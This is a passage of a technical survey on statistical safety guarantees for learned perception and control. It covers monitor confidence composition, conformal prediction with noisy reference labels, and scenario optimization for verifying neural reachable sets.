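All these bounds describe how often a proof's assumptions hold on average. Checking during a run whether they still hold would also let the system switch to a backup controller if they don't. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) builds a separate monitor for each assumption of a proof. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption is true, given the sensor readings so far. The method calibrates the monitors individually and then combines their outputs into one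 confidence that the proof applies.

They test this on a version of Mountain Car with noisy measurements and two possible hills, one steeper than the other. The proof assumes that the car is on the less steep hill and started in a region from which the verifier could prove success. One monitor simulates many possible starting positions and noise levels and weights them by how well they fit the readings. The other checks whether the last six readings are consistent with the equations of motion. In a separate test, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline, and in a third of the runs one of its fins may get stuck.

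If both assumptions must hold, the simplest rule is to multiply the two confidences. Ruchkin and colleagues compare this with a weighted average and with two methods that learn from runs in which both monitors were recorded. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the system would succeed. The "gap" is the average difference, in percentage points, between the stated confidence and the actual success rate. The "ranking" is the probability that a monitor gives a higher confidence to a random successful case than to a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

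| Method | Mountain Car: gap | Mountain Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: gap | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 28.5 | 0.70 | 11.1 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 24.1 | 0.67 | 23.9 | 0.66 |
| Product | 12.9 | 0.78 | 10.7 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 22.3 | 0.74 | 18.8 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression (joint data) | 12.9 | 0.76 | 7.9 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate (joint data) | 32.8 | 0.76 | 14.0 | 0.92 |

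Every combination ranks cases better than either monitor alone. The weighted average is less accurate than the product because the proof requires both assumptions to hold. If one is certainly true and the other certainly false, equal weights give a confidence of 50%, although the proof doesn't apply. Joint data helps logistic regression with the underwater vehicle, but the Bayesian estimate has the largest gap of all in Mountain Car.

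A gap of 10 to 13 percentage points is too large for a safety claim, and the theory doesn't guarantee a much smaller one. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the product of the monitors' confidences is x, and those confidences can be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂, both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). In Mountain Car, the largest errors they measured for the two monitors were about 16 and 32 percentage points. With errors that large, a combined confidence of 95% guarantees only about a 50% probability that both assumptions hold.

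The theorem also requires the two assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as conservative unless a common cause can violate both. That warning is right for redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough. But when both assumptions have to hold, a common cause makes the product of their probabilities too low. If each assumption fails 10% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, while the product is 81%. The product is too high only when the assumptions tend to fail at different times.

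Ruchkin and colleagues also tried penalizing overconfidence when they calibrated the individual monitors. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the product went from being up to 18 percentage points too confident to being too cautious at every level of confidence. In Mountain Car, the product remained up to 18 points too confident. The model monitor became more cautious on average, but its predictions of 90% or more became less reliable.

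## Position estimates calibrated against imperfect reference measurements

Every error bound so far came from comparing a network's estimates with the true values. In Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues could read the true position from the simulator. Outside a simulator, engineers have to measure the position, and their measurements contain errors. The conformal score is then the distance between the estimate and this reference measurement, so the bound applies to the estimate's distance from the reference, not from the true position. Most papers don't address this difference, but *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) explicitly limits its method to settings where engineers know the full true state during calibration.

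### References used in practice

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) describes a system that stops a robot arm before it can hit a person. Cameras locate 13 of the person's joints, and a network predicts where each will be over the next 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted position, large enough to contain the joint with probability 99.99%. A verifier then checks that the robot can stop without touching any place the body could occupy. The reference positions come from Human3.6M, a public dataset that combines video of people with marker-based motion capture.

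Thumm and colleagues give no error for these reference positions and treat them as exact. The positions must be slightly off, because the markers sit on the skin and software has to infer where the joint is inside the body. The median sphere has a volume of 0.09 cubic metres, or a radius of about 28 centimetres, so an error of a centimetre or two would make little difference. Rare large errors are more worrying, because motion capture that is badly wrong once in 10,000 readings would fail as often as the spheres are allowed to.

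*VICON* (2026), which tracks objects held in a person's hand, uses 47,222 motion-capture frames for evaluation, in which at least four markers were visible and fitted together to within 2 millimetres. The 2-millimetre figure measures how well the markers agree with one another. It would not change if the whole motion-capture system were shifted by a centimetre relative to the cameras, so the two systems also had to be aligned using static scenes. Selecting frames this way can exclude moments when a hand covers the object and hides its markers, and a camera-based tracker probably struggles at the same moments. An error bound calibrated only on the remaining frames would not cover the excluded ones.

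For aircraft, the reference is often satellite positioning. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) estimate a landing aircraft's position from images of the runway and compare it with differential GPS, which corrects satellite signals using ground stations at known locations. Differential GPS is accurate to a few centimetres or about a metre, depending on the method. They fit standard probability distributions to the errors instead of using conformal prediction, but an imperfect reference affects both approaches in the same way. They also test on photographs in which people marked joints by hand, and note that some of the measured error comes from ambiguous or subjective marking.

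### Too cautious or far too confident

Suppose an estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a perfect reference and plenty of data, the 95% error bound is 1.96.

If the reference has independent errors of the same size, the difference between estimate and reference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The bound rises to 1.96 × √2 = 2.77, and the estimator's true error stays within it 99.4% of the time. The 95% claim is still correct, but the bound is 41% larger than necessary.

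Now suppose that the reference shares 80% of the estimator's error, so that when the estimate is 1 too high, the reference is 0.8 too high. The measured difference is a fifth of the true error, and the bound shrinks to 0.39. The true error stays within 0.39 just 30.5% of the time, but the engineers would claim 95%. They couldn't detect the problem from the calibration data, because the estimator and the reference agree closely. This happens even though the reference is more accurate than the estimator, with an error standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1.

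| Error of the reference | Error bound | True error within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 95.0% |
| Independent, as large as the estimator's | 2.77 | 99.4% |
| 80% of the estimator's error | 0.39 | 30.5% |
| 10% of the estimator's error | 1.76 | 92.2% |
| Constant offset of 1, absent from the estimator | 2.65 | 99.2% |
| Constant offset of 1, also present in the estimator | 1.96 | 83.0% |

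If the reference error has standard deviation s, in units of the estimator's error standard deviation, and correlation ρ with the estimator's error, the measured difference has variance 1 + s² − 2ρs. The bound is too small whenever ρ is greater than s/2. When the reference is very accurate, even a slight correlation can make the bound too small, but not by much.

Shared errors are common in position measurement. A reference trajectory may use the same GPS receiver as the estimator, or a LiDAR map that engineers aligned with that receiver's data. Training can also create shared errors, as in the last row of the table. If a motion-capture system always places a joint slightly too low, a network trained on its data learns to do the same, and calibration against the same system can't detect the offset. Thumm and colleagues both train and calibrate their motion predictor on Human3.6M positions,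 so their calibration probably wouldn't reveal a constant offset in the dataset.

### When noisy labels are harmless

A position reference is a label, the machine learning term for the recorded answer for an example. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue that errors in calibration labels usually make conformal prediction more cautious, so users can safely ignore these errors.

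The argument requires noisy scores to be larger than true scores in the sense that, for every threshold, the noisy score is no more likely than the true score to fall below it. A new noisy score stays within the calibrated bound with probability at least 1 − δ, so the true score does too.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that this condition holds in several cases. When the score is the distance between prediction and label, they assume that the prediction equals the average true value for that input and that the noise spreads the labels further around it. For a method that predicts a lower and an upper limit, they assume symmetric noise that is independent of everything else, true values with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and limits on either side of the median. In classification, they assume that noise replaces a random share of labels with uniformly drawn classes and that the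 classifier ranks the classes in the right order. An error shared by the label and the estimator breaks the condition for distance scores, because it pulls the label towards the prediction.

One test with real labels used photographs that about 50 people had each sorted into ten classes. Calibration used one person's answers, which differed from the majority vote for about 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority's answer about 93% of the time. In a regression test, the network predicted how attractive people would find a photograph. Calibrating on the average of ten ratings instead of about 200 widened the intervals and again gave coverage above the target.

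A majority vote is also an imperfect reference, and some questions have no single correct answer. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) therefore predicts how people's answers would be distributed. But a limited number of annotators gives only a noisy estimate of that distribution, so the reference is still imperfect.

Einbinder and colleagues also found cases where coverage fell below the target. In simulated regression data, noise that pulled labels towards their average made the intervals too narrow. Noise that always pushed labels upwards did the same when the model was trained on the shifted labels, but not when it was trained on correct ones. This matches the last two rows of the table above. In classification, coverage fell when members of the rarest class were labelled as the most common one, as may happen when a doctor overlooks a rare disease.

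The worst case occurs when the wrong labels happen to agree with the model's mistakes. Relabelling 5% of the examples in this way reduced coverage from 90% to about 85%, and 7% in a regression test reduced it to about 83%. Coverage can't fall further than this. If at most a share ε of labels is wrong, then a new example has a noisy score within the bound and a correct label with probability at least 1 − δ − ε, and in that case its true score is within the bound too. To guarantee 1 − δ for the truth, engineers can therefore calibrate with δ − ε in place of δ. (Einbinder and colleagues give a similar correction, but their printed formula adds the noise to the allowed failure probability when it should subtract it.)

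They consider the harmful kinds of noise unlikely outside deliberate attacks. That may be reasonable for photographs labelled by people who never see the model's prediction, but it is a poor assumption for a position reference that shares sensors, maps or training data with the estimator.

### Subtracting the noise

Later work tries to recover the smaller bound that correct labels would have given. In the normal example with independent errors, this only requires subtracting the reference's variance of 1 from the measured variance of 2, which leaves a variance of 1 and a bound of 1.96.

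Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, extend this idea to errors that aren't normal. For a candidate bound, they tabulate how often the model's intervals contain each possible value, separately for each recorded label. Noise blurs this table in a known way, so they use deconvolution, the standard technique for undoing a blur, to estimate the table for true labels. From that estimate they compute how often the intervals contain the true label, and they lower the bound until this frequency falls to the target.

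They tested the method on models that estimate a person's age from an X-ray. They added normally distributed noise to the calibration labels, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the ages. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives interval lengths in standard deviations of age.

| Calibration | Chest: coverage | Chest: length | Hand: coverage | Hand: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90.0% | 0.58 | 90.1% | 0.66 |
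| Noisy labels, no correction | 96.1% | 0.95 | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Corrected, noise level known | 90.6% | 0.67 | 90.1% | 0.74 |
| Corrected, noise level set 25% too high | 88.5% | 0.60 | 89.7% | 0.60 |

The correction removes most of the excess length, but the corrected bound is an estimate, and the usual conformal guarantee no longer applies to it. The correction also depends on knowing the noise distribution. If the noise level is unknown, Cohen and colleagues estimate it from the images where the model is most certain, assuming that almost all the remaining uncertainty there comes from the labels. They estimated 0.205 when the true noise level was 0.2, and 0.314 when it was 0.3.

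A more serious problem for position references is the assumption that, given the true position, the reference's noise doesn't depend on the image. This assumption is false if fog or a faulty map affects both the reference and the estimator. Suppose both errors have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.3. The measured error then has variance 1.4, so the uncorrected 95% bound is 2.32, which contains the true error 98% of the time. Subtracting the reference's variance leaves 0.4, which gives a corrected 95% bound of 1.24. That bound contains the true error only 78% of the time.

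For classification, Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, do prove a guarantee. They assume that a known share ε of labels is replaced by classes drawn uniformly at random. The observed coverage Fₙ is then a mixture of the true coverage F and the coverage Fᵣ of random labels, which can be computed from the sizes of the sets:

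F = (Fₙ − εFᵣ)/(1 − ε).

Because F is only estimated, Penso and colleagues raise the target by a safety term that depends on the number of calibration examples but not on the number of classes. With 5,000 examples, 20% noise and 95% confidence, this term is 3.1 percentage points, whereas allowing for the worst possible 20% of wrong labels would raise the target by 20 points. With 1,000 examples the term is 7 points, which would push a 95% target above 100%. In their experiments, the method reached its target without the extra term.

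Related methods make similar assumptions. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) also treats label errors as independent of the input once the true class is known. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers bounds that change after each new observation and requires uniform noise with a known rate.

### Adding a margin

A safety proof needs a correction that remains valid when the errors are shared. Let x be the true position at some moment, y the network's estimate and r the reference. By the triangle inequality,

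|y − x| ≤ |y − r| + |r − x|.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the position estimate y stays within η of the reference measurement r for a whole new run with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the reference stays within b of the true position for a whole run with probability at least 1 − γ. By the union bound, both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ − γ. When they do, the true error never exceeds η + b during the run, so the verifier should use η + b as its error bound.

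This assumes nothing about how the two errors are related or how each is distributed. The new run doesn't need a reference on board, because the argument concerns what the reference would have shown. γ counts only once, however many calibration runs there are, because the conformal guarantee already applies to the measured scores, including their errors.

In the normal example, a reference that shares 80% of the estimator's error is within 0.8 × 1.96 = 1.57 of the truth 95% of the time. Adding this margin to the bound of 0.39 gives 1.96, the same bound a perfect reference would have given, but the guarantee is only 90%. With independent errors, the margin raises the bound from 2.77 to 4.73, when 1.96 would have been enough.

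For the robot driving towards a wall, the error bound η was 27 centimetres, and the proof allowed up to 30. If the laser rangefinder is accurate to 2 centimetres throughout a run with probability 99%, the bound becomes 29 centimetres, and the robot stops in time with probability at least 94%. A rangefinder accurate only to 4 centimetres would raise the bound to 31 centimetres, which is more than the proof allows, so no probability of stopping in time could be claimed. For the robot arm, adding a 2-centimetre margin would increase the volume of the median sphere by about 23%.

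Engineers can't take b and γ directly from a data sheet if it describes only single readings, as most do, because b and γ apply to whole runs. If 99.9% of readings are within b and a run contains 500 of them, the union bound guarantees only that at least half of all runs are free of larger errors. Engineers can instead compare the reference with a better instrument over whole runs and compute b by conformal prediction too. For γ = 1%, this takes at least 99 runs. The better instrument's error also needs a margin, unless it is negligible. Timing errors belong in b as well. If the clocks of the camera and the rangefinder differ by 50 milliseconds, the reference position of a robot moving at 2 metres per second is off by 10 centimetres.

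Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, use a similar margin for robots that map their surroundings while estimating their own position. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible positions for each landmark relative to the robot. To find which robot positions are consistent with the map, they replace this set with its centre and widen the landmark's region on the map by the set's radius. If the initial bounds are certain instead of probabilistic, the resulting sets are certain to contain the robot's true position. A reference of this kind would have its own b.

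### Exact labels and simulated sensor data

A simulator avoids reference errors, but its sensor data aren't real. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrated a chair detector in simulated rooms and then used it on a real four-legged robot. Each room's score was how far they had to extend the detector's boxes on every side to enclose all the chairs, from every sampled viewpoint. For a safety rate of 85%, the bound was 73 centimetres.

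The robot never hit a chair in 100 new simulated rooms. It was safe in 27 of 30 real layouts (90%), which Dixit and colleagues take as confirmation that the bound holds on hardware. But 30 trials are too few to be sure. If the true safety rate were only 80%, a result at least this good would still occur about 12% of the time. The three failures also don't prove that the simulated sensor data were at fault, since the real layouts contained four to eight chairs and the simulated rooms only one to five.

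The conformal guarantee doesn't carry over from simulation to reality, because real and simulated scores aren't exchangeable. If the probability that a score stays within any given threshold differs by at most d between simulation and reality, the real coverage is at least 1 − δ − d. The simulator's exact labels don't help to find d, because d depends on effects in real sensor data, such as glare or missing readings from dark surfaces.

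Engineers could render a synthetic copy of each real image and compare the network's estimates for the two. If the two estimates differ by at most c throughout a run with probability 1 − κ, the triangle inequality gives an error bound of η + c with probability 1 − δ − κ. But the simulated runs must visit the same places as the real ones, which is hard to ensure when the controller reacts to the estimates. Rendering the copy also requires the camera's true position, so this method is still subject to the reference error.

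Counting violations in real runs is simpler. The engineers use simulation to choose a threshold η before the real runs, then check whether the measured error stays within η − b in every run. If it does in 59 independent runs, then with 95% confidence, the measured error in a new run of the same kind exceeds η − b with probability at most 5%. The true error therefore exceeds η with probability at most 5% + γ, even if the simulated images were unrealistic.

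## Collision avoidance with a learned safe set: scenario optimization and conformal prediction compared

In the cases so far, a neural network estimated a position or predicted a movement, and a separate calculation determined which errors were safe. A network can also learn the result of the safety analysis, which is the set of starting states from which a system can avoid an accident. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, train such networks for three vehicles that must not collide and for a rocket that must land. They sample states from the learned set, simulate a run from each, and bound the share of states in the set that are unsafe. They justify this bound both by conformal prediction and by scenario optimization, a method from control engineering. Later authors found a mistake in both justifications, but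 Lin and Bansal's numbers still hold.

### A value for every starting state

Each of the three vehicles moves at a constant speed of 0.6 and can only steer. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, so nine numbers describe the state of all three. Two vehicles collide if they come within 0.25 of each other.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis gives every starting state x a value V(x). This value is the smallest distance between any two vehicles during the run, minus 0.25, when the vehicles steer to make that distance as large as possible. If the best steering keeps them at least 0.4 apart, for example, V(x) is 0.15. The vehicles can avoid a collision if V(x) is positive and can't otherwise. They stay safe by always turning in the direction that raises the value fastest.

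V solves a partial differential equation. Standard solvers work on a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, nine dimensions would require 10¹⁸ points. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. The effort depends on how complicated the solution is, not directly on the number of dimensions. But the learned value is only approximate, so it can be positive for a state from which the learned steering leads to a collision.

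The remedy is to accept only states whose learned value is above some cut-off c. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, find c by repeated sampling. They simulate runs from N random states in the current set, raise c to the highest learned value of any state that led to a collision, and repeat with new samples until a round contains no collisions. For a single car with a deliberately undertrained network, this took four rounds of 75,683 runs and gave a set that is at least 99.9% safe. This method is sensitive to outliers. If one state with a high learned value leads to a collision, the set loses every state with a lower value, including many safe ones.

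### Trading certainty for volume

The 2023 method allows some collisions. Fix a set, draw N states from it at random, simulate a run from each and count the k runs that end in a collision. Then choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. The smallest such ε is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

For the three vehicles, the largest set without any sampled collisions has a volume of 0.56 (apparently as a share of all the states considered) and is at least 99.999% safe. Lowering the cut-off enlarges the set to 0.81 but reduces the assured safety level to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal consider this a good trade-off, and for many purposes it is. But the bound on the unsafe share is 26 times as large, and the additional unsafe states must lie mostly in the added part of the set, because the smaller set contains almost none.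 If the samples were uniform, up to 0.084% of the added states could be unsafe, about three times the limit for the whole enlarged set.

They use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which lowers the safety bound only slightly with this many simulations. In one set, 731 of 3,684,118 runs ended in a collision. This set is at least 99.979% safe at 90% confidence, and at least about 99.973% safe at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. With such a small β, engineers can also compare several sets and keep the best. If they list 1,000 cut-offs in advance, the union bound reduces the confidence only to 1 − 10⁻¹³.

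The rocket has six state variables, and a state is safe if the rocket reaches the landing zone from it. The learned values were often worse than the steering they produced. Some trajectories left the region on which the network had been trained and still landed. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network to predict the outcomes of simulated runs, without changing the steering. At an assured level of 99.99%, retraining increases the safe volume from 0.334 to 0.366. When the rocket also has to avoid no-go zones, the original network yields no usable set at that level, and the retrained one yields a volume of 0.19. For the three vehicles, retraining increases the volume only from 0.782 to 0.8.

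### Scenario optimization

Scenario optimization starts from a different problem, in which engineers want to minimize some quantity, such as a design's size, while keeping a high probability that the design works. The probability requirement is called a chance constraint. Suppose they want to reserve the shortest strip of ground in which a drone will land with probability at least 1 − ε. They must choose two numbers, the positions of the strip's left and right ends. They don't know the distribution of landing points, so they can't calculate the probability that the drone will land in a given strip.

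They can record N landings and choose the shortest strip that contains them all. The next landing misses the strip only if it is further left or further right than every recorded one. Two of the N + 1 landings are at the extremes, and if the landings are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability of a miss is 2/(N + 1). With 99 recorded landings, this is 2%.

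The same argument works for many other designs. If the problem is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted designs is also permitted, then at most d samples determine the best design, where d is the number of decision variables. A new sample violates the design only if it would be one of the determining samples if it were included, so the average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1). For a guarantee with confidence 1 − β, the binomial condition above applies with k = d − 1. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.30% for one variable, 1.6% for ten and about 11.6% for a hundred. The last bound is close to the actual average violation probability, which is 10% if all hundred variables are needed to fit the samples.

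Engineers may also discard samples to shorten the strip. If they always discard the rightmost landing, three landings matter and the average probability of a miss rises from 2% to 3%. If they instead discard whichever end landing shortens the strip more, it rises to 3.5% for uniformly distributed landing points, because they choose after seeing the data. A theorem by Campi and Garatti covers any such choice. For r discarded samples, it extends the binomial sum up to r + d − 1 and multiplies the sum by C(r + d − 1, r), which is 2 for the strip with one discarded landing.

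*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) identifies when the simpler average (r + d)/(N + 1) holds. The discarded and decisive samples together must determine the design, so that removing any other sample changes nothing. Discarding the rightmost landing meets this condition, but discarding whichever end shortens the strip more does not, because that choice also depends on the gap at the end that the engineers leave alone.

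### One variable gives the conformal bound

Suppose the only decision variable is a threshold q, and the engineers want the smallest q that at most r of their n calibration scores exceed. The solution is the (n − r)-th smallest score. With one decision variable (d = 1), the extra factor is 1, and a new score exceeds q with average probability (r + 1)/(n + 1).

Conformal prediction uses the score with rank p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as its threshold. Scenario optimization gives the same threshold when it discards the r = n − p largest scores. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it discards the 49 largest, so both methods use the 951st smallest score and the average failure probability is 50/1,001. The binomial condition with k = r also reproduces the training-conditional guarantee. For 95% confidence that the threshold fails at most 5% of the time, both methods discard 38 scores.

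O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove both of these results and a further one in the opposite direction. They consider a convex problem with d variables in which no samples are discarded and exactly d are decisive. Each sample's score is the value of its constraint at the best design for all the samples, including the new one. For δ = d/(n + 1), the conformal prediction set contains exactly those new samples whose constraints the original design satisfies. The conformal guarantee therefore gives the scenario bound d/(n + 1). This is full rather than split conformal prediction, because the problem must be solved again for every candidate sample.

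This second direction and Calafiore's extension to discarded samples give only the average violation probability. For problems with several variables, the high-confidence bounds still come from scenario theory. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses that theory to calibrate several thresholds at once. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) treats both methods as rules that turn data into a set of accepted outcomes.

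### Counting first and choosing the error rate afterwards

Lin and Bansal's conformal proof sets the error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of collisions they have already counted. Dietrich and colleagues criticize this published error because engineers must fix the conformal error rate before counting collisions. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the same objection to the scenario proof, which requires the number of discarded samples to be fixed in advance.

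The Beta distribution describes the coverage of a threshold whose rank among the scores was chosen in advance. In Lin and Bansal's problem, the threshold itself is fixed, since a run either ends in a collision or doesn't, and the threshold's rank changes with the data. The safe share of a given set is a single unknown number, so it doesn't follow a Beta distribution, as Lin and Bansal state it does.

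Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, illustrate the danger with two calibration runs. A collision scores 1, a safe run scores 0, and the threshold is the smaller of the two runs' scores. Conformal prediction then guarantees, with at least 81% confidence, that a new score stays within the threshold with probability at least 10%. If the true collision probability is 95%, both runs collide in about 90% of cases. The threshold is then 1, and the guarantee holds trivially because no score can exceed 1. In the other 10% of cases the threshold is 0, and an engineer who concludes that the collision probability is at most 90% is always wrong.

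Being wrong in 10% of all cases is within the 19% that the stated confidence allows. The problem is harder when the engineer may pick any rank after seeing the scores. Each rank can fail on different calibration sets, so the chances of failure may add up. Dietrich and colleagues therefore divide β by N + 1.

They measure the resulting penalty on the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a system that can behave chaotically. They fit an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end states, then use new samples to bound the probability that a future end state falls outside it. The holdout method counts the new samples outside the ellipse and applies the binomial bound. The table gives averages over 50 trials with β = 10⁻⁹.

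| New samples | Holdout bound | Conformal bound with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The penalty raises the bound by about a quarter with 1,500 samples and by 15% with 15,000. The 2.26% bound corresponds to only about five violations in 1,500 samples, so most of it comes from the strict choice of β.

Lin and Bansal's figures don't need the penalty. The engineers fixed the set and the definition of a collision beforehand, so the binomial bound is valid even though k is known only afterwards. Coppola and Mazo are right that the conformal proof is invalid, but its formula is the same binomial bound they recommend instead. The penalty would lower the safety bound for the set with 731 collisions only from 99.973% to 99.972%. The correction matters more for small samples and for later work that relies on the conformal proof, such as *Bridging Model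 Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025).

### Which method to use

Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimization for choosing a design and certifying it with the same data. They say conformal prediction can help adjust a poor original set, but that one-variable scenario optimization makes an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples.

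There is a strong case for the holdout method when simulations take little computation. In an earlier study, *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) divided 3,000 samples of the oscillator between fitting a set and testing it. They compared the results with wait-and-judge, a scenario method that uses all the samples to fit the set, then counts the decisive ones by removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again.

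| Samples for fitting | Samples for testing | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% |
| 3,000 (wait-and-judge) | none | 3.5% |

The holdout method took 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for wait-and-judge. For a simulated drone with six state variables, the best holdout split gave 1.9% in under a minute, while wait-and-judge gave 5.1% in five and a half hours. Engineers using the holdout method have to divide the data so that there are enough samples to fit a good set and enough left for testing to show that it is good.

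The evidence that conformal prediction needs more samples is weaker. In one comparison with 1,047 samples, the conformal procedure shrank the ellipse much more than the scenario procedure, which discarded only six samples, a number that came from a simplified formula. But the conformal threshold was set for 95% coverage on average, while the scenario threshold was set to guarantee 95% coverage with β = 10⁻⁹. Under the stricter requirement, the exact binomial calculation would let either method discard 15 samples, and both would return the same ellipse.

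The choice also depends on whether the engineers already have an error bound. A holdout test can show whether a given bound is good enough, but it doesn't supply one. Geng and colleagues needed a bound for each stretch of track before they could start verification, and conformal prediction with a rank fixed in advance provides that without any penalty.

Conformal prediction can also certify designs that are too complicated for scenario theory. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, use one set of samples to find a design and a second to calibrate it, because the optimizer has already adapted the design to the first set. The guarantee doesn't require convexity or depend on the number of variables. They also offer a version that computes the failure probability from the number of violations in the second set. This again means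 choosing the error rate after the count, but Hoeffding's inequality justifies the result directly. The resulting bound is loose. If all 1,000 new samples satisfy the constraint, their formula gives a failure probability of at most 4.0% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.30% from the binomial bound.

When a design depends on several conformal bounds, how engineers divide the allowed failure probability among them affects the system's behavior. In Calafiore's example, a controller chooses the largest input that keeps the predicted output, plus a conformal margin, below a limit for four steps. Each plan allows a total failure probability of 22%. When the later steps get a larger share, the average input is 0.349 and the output exceeds the limit in 1.7% of runs. A smaller share for those steps reduces the average input to 0.237 and the violations to 0.25%.

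### Safe for which states?

A figure such as "99.974% safe" also depends on how the engineers sampled the states. Lin and Bansal sample from a distribution they choose over the learned set and interpret the result as a share of the set's volume, but vehicles in operation don't visit all parts of that volume equally often.

Suppose each of the nine state variables stays within half of its range in operation, so the vehicles visit 1/512 of all the states considered. The unsafe states make up at most 0.026% of a set with volume 0.81, but they could all lie in the part the vehicles visit, which would make up to about 11% of the visited states unsafe. The stricter set, with a volume of 0.56 and a level of 99.999%, would limit this share to about 0.3%.

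Using a learned safe set in a safety filter, as is common, makes such a concentration more likely. The filter lets another controller drive until the learned value falls close to the cut-off, and then takes over, so the runs that test the filter begin near the edge of the set. The unsafe states still in the set are also most likely to be there, since raising the cut-off removed the states that led to collisions.

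Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues also choose a uniform distribution for their starting states. They argue that turning this kind of result into a guarantee for every state would require assumptions about how quickly the dynamics change, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling by using an automated prover to bound how far the network deviates from the differential equation anywhere in the region of interest. When the prover finds a state where the deviation is too large, they train the network further on that state. Their guarantee doesn't depend on a sampling distribution, but it still assumes the equations of motion are right.

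Engineers who want to keep the statistical approach can sample starting states from operating records. The binomial bound then applies to the states the vehicles encounter in operation, as long as the sampled states are independent and future operation resembles the past. Supporting a 99.974% safety probability at 95% confidence would take about 11,500 such states without a collision, and a new controller would require new recordings.

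## A car among pedestrians: when the controller changes the data

Every new controller needs new recordings. This causes a deeper problem when the controller relies on the conformal bound, as is common when a car plans a path among pedestrians.

Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk and keeps a safe distance plus an error bound from that path. Engineers record pedestrians while the car drives with a cautious bound of 2 metres, and find that the predictions are nearly always accurate to within 1 metre. They give the planner a bound of 1 metre. The car now passes closer, pedestrians who used to walk straight on step aside, and the predictions get worse. The old and new runs aren't exchangeable, so the 1-metre bound is not guaranteed to hold. If the engineers recalibrate, the new bound changes the controller again.

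Geng and colleagues avoided this circularity because they collected their runs with the controller they verified and used the bound only in the proof. Here, the bound also determines how the car drives.

### Different situations and different reactions

A controller can change which situations occur. For example, a faster car encounters more pedestrians at close range. A controller can also change how others react. A pedestrian who would have crossed in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so the same starting position leads to a different path. Error rates recorded separately for each situation, like TaxiNet's, can remain valid when the mix of situations changes, but they don't account for reactions that never occurred under the old controller.

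A change in the situations a system encounters can alone invalidate a guarantee, even when no one else is present. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single position x that starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The engineers' model assumes that an input u moves the system at velocity u, but the actual velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which moves the system away from the limit, so every calibration run is safe.

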